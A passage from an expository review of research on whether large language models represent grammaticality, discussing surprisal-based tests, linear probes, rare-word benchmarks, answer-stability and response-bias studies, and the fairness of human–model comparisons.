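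The remaining prediction was the overlap that Leivada, Dentella and Günther had found. To measure it without choosing a threshold, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a grammatical sentence drawn at random from the whole pool has a better score than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. In the invented example above, the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in six of the nine possible combinations, so the AUC is 0.67.

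On five collections of English sentences, the AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences never exceeded 0.75, while accuracy on minimal pairs was about 80%. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried five ways of scoring a sentence, some of which corrected for its length or for how common its words are. Averaging over the words helped somewhat, but the scores of the two groups still overlapped heavily.

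They also argue that no threshold on raw probability could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A language has no longest sentence, and the probabilities of all its sentences can't add up to more than one, so long grammatical sentences must have extremely small probabilities. For any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable. Noam Chomsky made a similar point in 1957, when he wrote that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be mixed throughout a ranking by statistical likelihood.

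Both groups therefore agree about the overlap. Leivada, Dentella and Günther see it as a reason to doubt that probabilities reveal grammatical knowledge. But Hu, Wilcox and colleagues are right on the narrow point that one should expect overlap even from a model that has such knowledge.

But two of their three successful predictions are weak evidence about whether models have learned grammar. A program that used only word frequencies would also give similar probabilities to two sentences with nearly the same words, and fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a mixed pool. The 80% accuracy on pairs and the match with human ratings are better evidence.

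### Cold water and cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues raise a different objection in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025, revised 2026). Earlier studies paired grammatical sentences only with ungrammatical ones, so ungrammaticality was the only thing that could raise surprisal. Leivada and colleagues compare this to judging the salt in a dish from the diner's grimace, which too much oregano could also cause.

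Leivada, Dentella and Günther wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the last two words of each in four ways. They expected the ungrammatical change to raise surprisal the most and the harmless change to raise it the least.

| Change | New ending | Rise in surprisal across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Less common but normal | cold beer | Smallest in all eight |
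| Ungrammatical | water cold | Clearly above the normal change in all eight |
| Pragmatically odd (possible but strange) | cold tears | No reliable difference from ungrammatical in seven, higher in one |
| Semantically odd (nobody can drink it) | cold laptops | Higher than ungrammatical in all eight |

The models ranged from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality has no distinct surprisal signature, so a rise in surprisal doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. They grant that the models distinguish well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones "to a good degree", but they think this reflects only how rare the word patterns are in the training text.

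The experiment is good evidence against using surprisal to detect ungrammatical sentences. A sentence could be much more surprising than another because of its grammar, its meaning or the situation it describes.

The experiment does not refute the minimal-pair method, in which the researcher knows in advance which sentence is ungrammatical and does not have to infer it from the model's probabilities. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical and express different messages, so they are not a minimal pair in the sense of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues. Their theory implies that a very unlikely message should raise surprisal, and gives no reason why a grammatical error should always raise it more. In this experiment, too, the models' average surprisal was much higher for the ungrammatical sentence than for the grammatical one.

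The comparison between kinds of oddity is also less general than the paper's title. The study tests only one type of grammatical error, an adjective placed after its noun. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the order is normal in Spanish, which is also in multilingual models' training data.

The error is also mild in English. "A glass of water cold" could continue with "enough to hurt his teeth", so it is wrong only if the sentence ends there. The faulty version even contains the common phrase "a glass of water". An error that no continuation could fix might have raised surprisal more.

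Still, the objection limits what success on minimal pairs can show. A model that assigns a higher probability to "cold water" than to "water cold" is sensitive to the difference between them, but this doesn't show whether it treats "water cold" as ungrammatical or just as unusual, like the laptops. Researchers have to look at more than the final probability to find out.

### Is grammaticality represented inside the network?

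Before a language model produces its probabilities, it turns the text into lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, the hidden states contain information about grammaticality in an easily readable form.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained such a probe on up to 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, together with copies damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then tested the probe on BLiMP and other collections whose errors are much subtler. Roger Levy, who had signed the letter, is a co-author.

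In six models, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP's pooled set with an AUC between about 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for length-corrected probabilities. It also did slightly better on pairs. A probe trained only on English usually beat probabilities in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Chinese, at least on pooled sentences.

The probe did worse than probabilities on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one makes less sense, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". This result is the most directly relevant to the laptop experiment. If the probe had simply measured how unusual a sentence is, it should have done well on these pairs too. Wang and colleagues also found only weak to moderate correlations between the probe's scores and the probabilities, from 0.09 to 0.47.

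Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones and subtracted the second average from the first. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, the probe is

$$\theta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \text{classify } x \text{ as grammatical if } \theta\cdot x>0$$

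where $x$ is the hidden state of a new sentence, after subtracting the overall average. This is a fixed threshold of the kind that Leivada, Dentella and Günther asked for, but it applies to the hidden state and not to the probability.

Li and Kim built the probe from example sentences in linguistics publications and tested it on BLiMP's 67 types of contrast. They counted a type as a success if the probe beat one with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of types in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, to 94.0% in one with 14 billion.

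To check that the probe was not just picking up probability, the researchers built versions of it from misleading examples, taking the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

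They also tested probes on kinds of contrast other than the ones they were built on. A probe built on one type of grammatical error succeeded on other types in an average of 55.9% of the combinations they tried. Probes for grammar succeeded on contrasts in plausibility, truth and similar properties only 11.2% of the time. This separation between grammar and other properties is incomplete, but much sharper than any in the surprisal data.

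These findings count against the view that models represent only how unusual a sentence is. They don't show that a surprisal threshold can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the probes are not very accurate either. In five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged only 66.6% on English. Li and Kim report that judging single sentences with the probe was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs.

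A probe trained on labelled examples shows that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality, but not that the model uses this information to choose its next word. A more direct test would be to change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see what the model then writes.

### Do the models only know common words?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther suggested that models assign higher probabilities to well-formed sentences because these are more common in their training text. One version of this idea is that models have learned only which familiar words go together, and would no longer favor grammatical sentences if the words were rare.

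*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, September 2026) tested this by rebuilding all 67 types of BLiMP contrast three times, with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common words occur at least three times per million words of text, and the very rare ones at most about once in six million. One pair from the rare set is "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships".

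In every model, sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. But in the seven models not trained to follow instructions, accuracy on pairs was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for the very rare versions than for the common ones. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.6% to 76.0%.

Familiar word combinations can't explain this either. White and Arase looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the combinations in the original BLiMP and 86.3% of those in the very rare version, yet average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. The models must be relying on something more general than memorized phrases, although it could still be a pattern such as "these" before a noun in "-s".

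Accuracy fell much more when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. On one set of passive sentences like these, accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points.

People have trouble with very rare words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs of sentences. On the types of pairs where models had declined, the speakers chose correctly 97.7% of the time with common words but 87.7% with very rare ones, and they answered "cannot decide" about twice as often with the rare words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear test sentences explain only part of it.

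White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable, and compared the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences in a pair. This method raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B, which its developers had trained further to follow requests, from 58.9% with sentence probabilities to 88.3%. The other two large instruction-tuned models improved by 8.7 and 12 points.

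This is the opposite of what Hu and Levy found in 2023, when they tested no chat models. For large chat models, asking whether a sentence is grammatical now works better than measuring its probability, at least when researchers compare the model's answers for the two sentences in a pair.

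## What have later comparisons of models and people found?

The OpenAI models of 2023 gave unstable answers and usually said "yes", but neither is true of newer models in general. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a study from Leivada's group, found that two of three models gave more stable answers than people in most languages.

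Moskvina and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 40 short comprehension questions in 12 languages. For example, after reading "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the models were asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. In each language, 40 native speakers took the same test (480 people in all), and each model took it 40 times. Every question appeared three times per session. They counted the three answers as stable if they were all correct or all wrong.

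| Model | More stable than people | No clear difference | Less stable than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 9 languages | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 9 |

People were more accurate than the models in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. In English, estimated accuracy was 94% for people, 91% for Grok-3, 82% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-V3.

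As with davinci3 in 2023, stable answers were not always a sign of knowledge. In Japanese, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 were more stable than people, but they were right only 59% and 51% of the time, compared with 98% for people. The measure counts answers as stable if all three are right or all three are wrong. Someone who is right 94% of the time and makes errors at random would therefore score only $0.94^3+0.06^3\approx 83\%$, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer would score 100%.

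As in 2023, stability also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws each answer. Moskvina and colleagues left it at each company's default. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, call comparisons of stability "unilluminating" because a model's stability depends on temperature and a person's depends on fatigue, motivation and practice. That seems right for arguments about a model's underlying language ability, but stability at the default setting still matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers.

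In a much larger test, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained errors, with 100 sentences per language. They ran each model three times at its default temperature. Accuracy was unstable, with a median gap of 22 percentage points between a model's best and worst run in the same language.

These sentences were unusually hard, because linguists had written them to trick models and kept only those that at least two of five models misjudged. A model's answers to such sentences are likely to vary. But Burkert and colleagues estimate that random variation would produce a gap of only about 10 points. Each sentence went to the model as a separate request, so if the 22-point figure is right, something other than chance must have shifted many answers at once.

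### From "yes" to "no"

In the 2023 experiment, "yes" meant that a sentence was grammatical, so a model with a bias toward the word "yes" would have given the same answers as one that accepted too many sentences. Later studies word their questions differently, which helps to distinguish these two tendencies.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven of them in English. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. With the yes/no question in English, the five models said "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the second option in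 the neutral version. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. His own counts suggest something else. These are GPT-4o's answers in English:

| Question | Accepts the statement | Rejects the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| Is it so? | 1,249 ("yes") | 2,145 ("no") |
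| Do you agree? | 1,417 ("yes") | 1,977 ("no") |
| Do you disagree? | 1,476 ("no") | 1,918 ("yes") |

In the last row, GPT-4o rejected the statement about as often as when it was asked whether it agreed, whereas a bias towards "no" should have produced extra acceptances. Braun reaches his conclusion by comparing the "no" answers in the last row with the rejections in the first, although "no" in the last row means acceptance. With the matching comparison, "no" became rarer in all five models. The models seem to tend to reject any statement they are asked about, at least in English legal texts.

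This complicates the results of M-GATE, where models were asked whether a sentence had "any grammar or spelling issues", so "no" meant that the sentence was fine. The models accepted 55% of the sentences, although half contained errors. They may have been too willing to accept sentences, as in 2023, or too willing to answer "no". Only asking the question both ways could show which. Either way, the bias is much weaker than in 2023, when 75% of answers were "yes", though the sentences were different. The two best models had the opposite bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported errors in about 60% of the sentences and Claude Fable 5 in about 55%.

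### How accurate are the judgments now?

Burkert and colleagues scored models on M-GATE with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers, and 29 of the 53 models did no better than chance. The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a sample of errors that the linguists had not selected for difficulty. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.90. So recent models are good at spotting ordinary errors but bad at spotting errors that people picked because models miss them. The newest models tested date from June 2026, and later ones may do better.

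Reasoning before answering changed some models' results substantially. It raised GPT-5.5's score from −0.07 to 0.18 but cut Grok 4.20's accuracy from 60% to 49%. Burkert and colleagues cite Hu and Levy's warning about prompting and claim only to measure how well models detect errors when asked.

They are less careful about people. They mention errors "that any native speaker would catch", but they also say many of their sentences contain mistakes native speakers often make. Some of the English items test formal rules, such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go". No ordinary speakers took the test, so nobody knows whether 68% is below the human average. Leivada, Dentella and Günther's second caveat applies here to a claim that models are worse than people.

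It applies equally to Johnsen's *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), a more favourable study. He asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5, using 80 sets in English and Norwegian. Some tested which verb moves to the front in a question, as in "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on all the English sets of this kind. On questions about two joined clauses, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", its ratings matched 83% of the time in English and 29% in Norwegian.

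Despite the title, Johnsen collected no human judgments. He set the expected ratings in advance, and they were not always clear even to him. In his methods, he lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but in his results he says that sentences of this type should generally count as well formed, a conflict that a few native speakers could have settled.

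### Should people be allowed to reread?

The comprehension questions that Moskvina and colleagues translated come from an earlier English study, which set off a second dispute between largely the same two camps. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Dentella, Günther, Leivada and two colleagues gave the 40 questions to seven models and 400 people. People were right about 90% of the time, and according to a summary by ICREA, the models collectively did significantly worse. Leivada (2025) concluded that intelligence and reasoning cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference, a far broader claim than 40 questions could support.

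Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, an early version of the paper by Rakshit and colleagues. Two of the team's four members, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, had signed the 2024 letter. The team suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the text, so it gave the same questions to 120 people. Half saw the text and the question together, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. People were 85.2% accurate with the text in view and 73.0% accurate without it. Falcon-180B had scored 76% and GPT-4 81%, so both scored higher than the people who couldn't reread.

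People who had the text in view still outperformed every model from the 2024 study, as that study had reported. Only two newer reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, did better than people in both conditions.

Rakshit and colleagues defend the harder condition as closer to ordinary comprehension. They argue that people usually hear a sentence once and reread a text because they failed to understand it, whereas searching the text for an answer is closer to solving a puzzle. One objection is that hiding the text imposes a memory limit that models do not have, since a model has the whole text available while it answers. Rakshit and colleagues accept that models have this advantage, but reply that some models' word predictions correlate with how long people take to read words that appear one at a time.

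That reply is weak, because a link between prediction and reading time has little bearing on how to test answers to questions. A test of whether models understand a text less well than people can should let people see the text. The harder condition instead measures how much people take in at one pass. On the fairer test, the 2024 finding holds for the models of that time but not for GPT-5. Moskvina and colleagues did not include GPT-5 or o1-mini, so their conclusion that even top-performing models fall short of people needs qualifying.

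The human score itself moved a good deal from study to study, on the same English questions:

| Study | Conditions | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Text hidden, each question once | 73.0% |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Text in view, each question once | 85.2% |
| The 2024 study | Rereading possible, questions repeated | about 90% |
| Moskvina and colleagues | Each question three times | about 94% (model estimate) |

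Rakshit and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% and 90% to two very easy check questions that the 2024 study included in its scores. But these questions made up only 5% of the trials, so perfect answers to them would raise a score of 85.2% to only 85.9%. Practice may explain more of the gap, since people in the 2023 grammar experiment also improved with repetition. Grok-3's 91% in English is higher than three of these four human scores.

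The answer key was also a problem. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The key lists "no" as the correct answer, but the story doesn't specify whether anyone kissed her back. Forty percent of the questions concern kissing, hugging or greeting, which people tend to return. People made more mistakes on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, two of the weakest models.

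When models answered at length, the 2024 study marked replies such as "not enough information" as wrong. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 new participants check 840 of these longer answers. At least 80% of the raters agreed that 191 answers marked wrong were right and that 54 marked right were wrong, a net gain for the models of about 16 percentage points. The raters did not reach that level of agreement on about 38% of the answers. Moskvina and colleagues asked for one-word replies, which avoids most of this problem, but they still scored "unclear" as an error.

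Rakshit and colleagues also gave their 120 participants seven sentences that the 2024 paper had used to illustrate models' poor grammar judgments. On a seven-point scale, the average human rating contradicted the paper's answer key for six of them. For example, people gave "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which the key counts as grammatical, about 2, and the faulty sentence about Russia almost 5. GPT-4o followed the key on five sentences when told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the school of linguistics behind the key. When told to answer as a linguist who studies usage, its answers had a correlation of 0.89 with those of ordinary speakers, though seven sentences are too few for much confidence in that number. Whether the model looks right or wrong can therefore depend on whose standard the prompt suggests.

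### If John is hungry, there is pizza

In May 2026, Leivada's group published *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues), a comparison that tried to treat models more like a population. They tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each person saw a third of the items, so roughly 25 people judged each item in each language, the same as the number of models. The text stayed on the screen while people typed their answers.

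The test used two kinds of "if" sentence. When Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€" and Paul doesn't mow it, most people infer that he didn't get the money, although strictly speaking he might have earned it some other way. When she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is presumably there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call the second kind a biscuit conditional.

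People drew the expected conclusion more than 88% of the time for sentences like the first, but only 57% of the time for the second. Models did as well as people on control questions, where the story settled the answer, and much worse on these. Morosi and colleagues found two main patterns:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, stuck to the strict logic of "if". Gemini 2.5 Pro, also in this group, gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn-type questions and 3% of the pizza-type ones.
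- Eight models read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 scored 97% on the first type and 17% on the second.

One small model, Falcon 7-B, tended to say "yes" to everything, so the old bias has not entirely disappeared.

The results are good evidence that most of these models, tested in late 2025, did not interpret conditionals as people do. But there is little evidence here that the models reasoned badly, because a model that infers nothing about the pizza has made no logical mistake. The grammar dispute involves the same distinction between following a rule and behaving like a person.

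Similar scores also don't make the two groups alike. Morosi and colleagues tested native speakers and excluded anyone who got fewer than six of nine filler questions right, but they kept all 25 models, including a version of DistilBERT that was built to copy answers out of a passage and got none of the critical questions right. Scoring "yes" as the correct answer about the pizza also hides how people responded. A group of models that always said "yes" would score 100% but resemble people less than a group that said it 57% of the time. That figure could come from individuals who vary their reading or from two camps who each stick to one, as with "themselves" in the 2023 experiment. If there are two camps, a model that sticks to one reading may be quite like an individual person.

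### Recommendations for comparing models with people

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, show that the problem with answer keys is common. They had 117 people answer questions from nine AI tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. When people judged whether a remark was supportive, their answers matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

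They distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like behaviour, which includes similar errors and similar uncertainty. Their five recommendations concern the second, and they map onto the caveats of Leivada, Dentella and Günther as follows:

| Recommendation | Caveat it answers | A case where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Use answers from real people as the standard | Human-like paradox | Johnsen's preset ratings |
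| Compare the whole spread of answers across a population | Human-like paradox | The 57% on pizza sentences |
| Record degrees of belief and confidence for each person | Human-like paradox | Yes-or-no answers set against model probabilities |
| Define the ability and its parts before choosing tasks | Unlicensed generalizations | Forty questions standing for all comprehension |
| Use richer tasks, closer to real life | Unlicensed generalizations | Short stories crowded with proper names |

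The first recommendation needs care when applied to grammar. Ying and colleagues exempt tasks with an objective standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, where copying human errors would be pointless. Leivada, Dentella and Günther treat grammaticality as having such a standard. On that view, researchers can use human answers to test whether a model behaves like a person, but not to decide which answers are correct.

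None of the five deals directly with double standards. Ying and colleagues do recommend collecting similar numbers of answers from models and people, and systematically adding or withholding information to see how each group responds. But they don't settle how to make a task equally natural for both. Rereading raises this problem because the same text on the same screen makes different demands on a person and a model.
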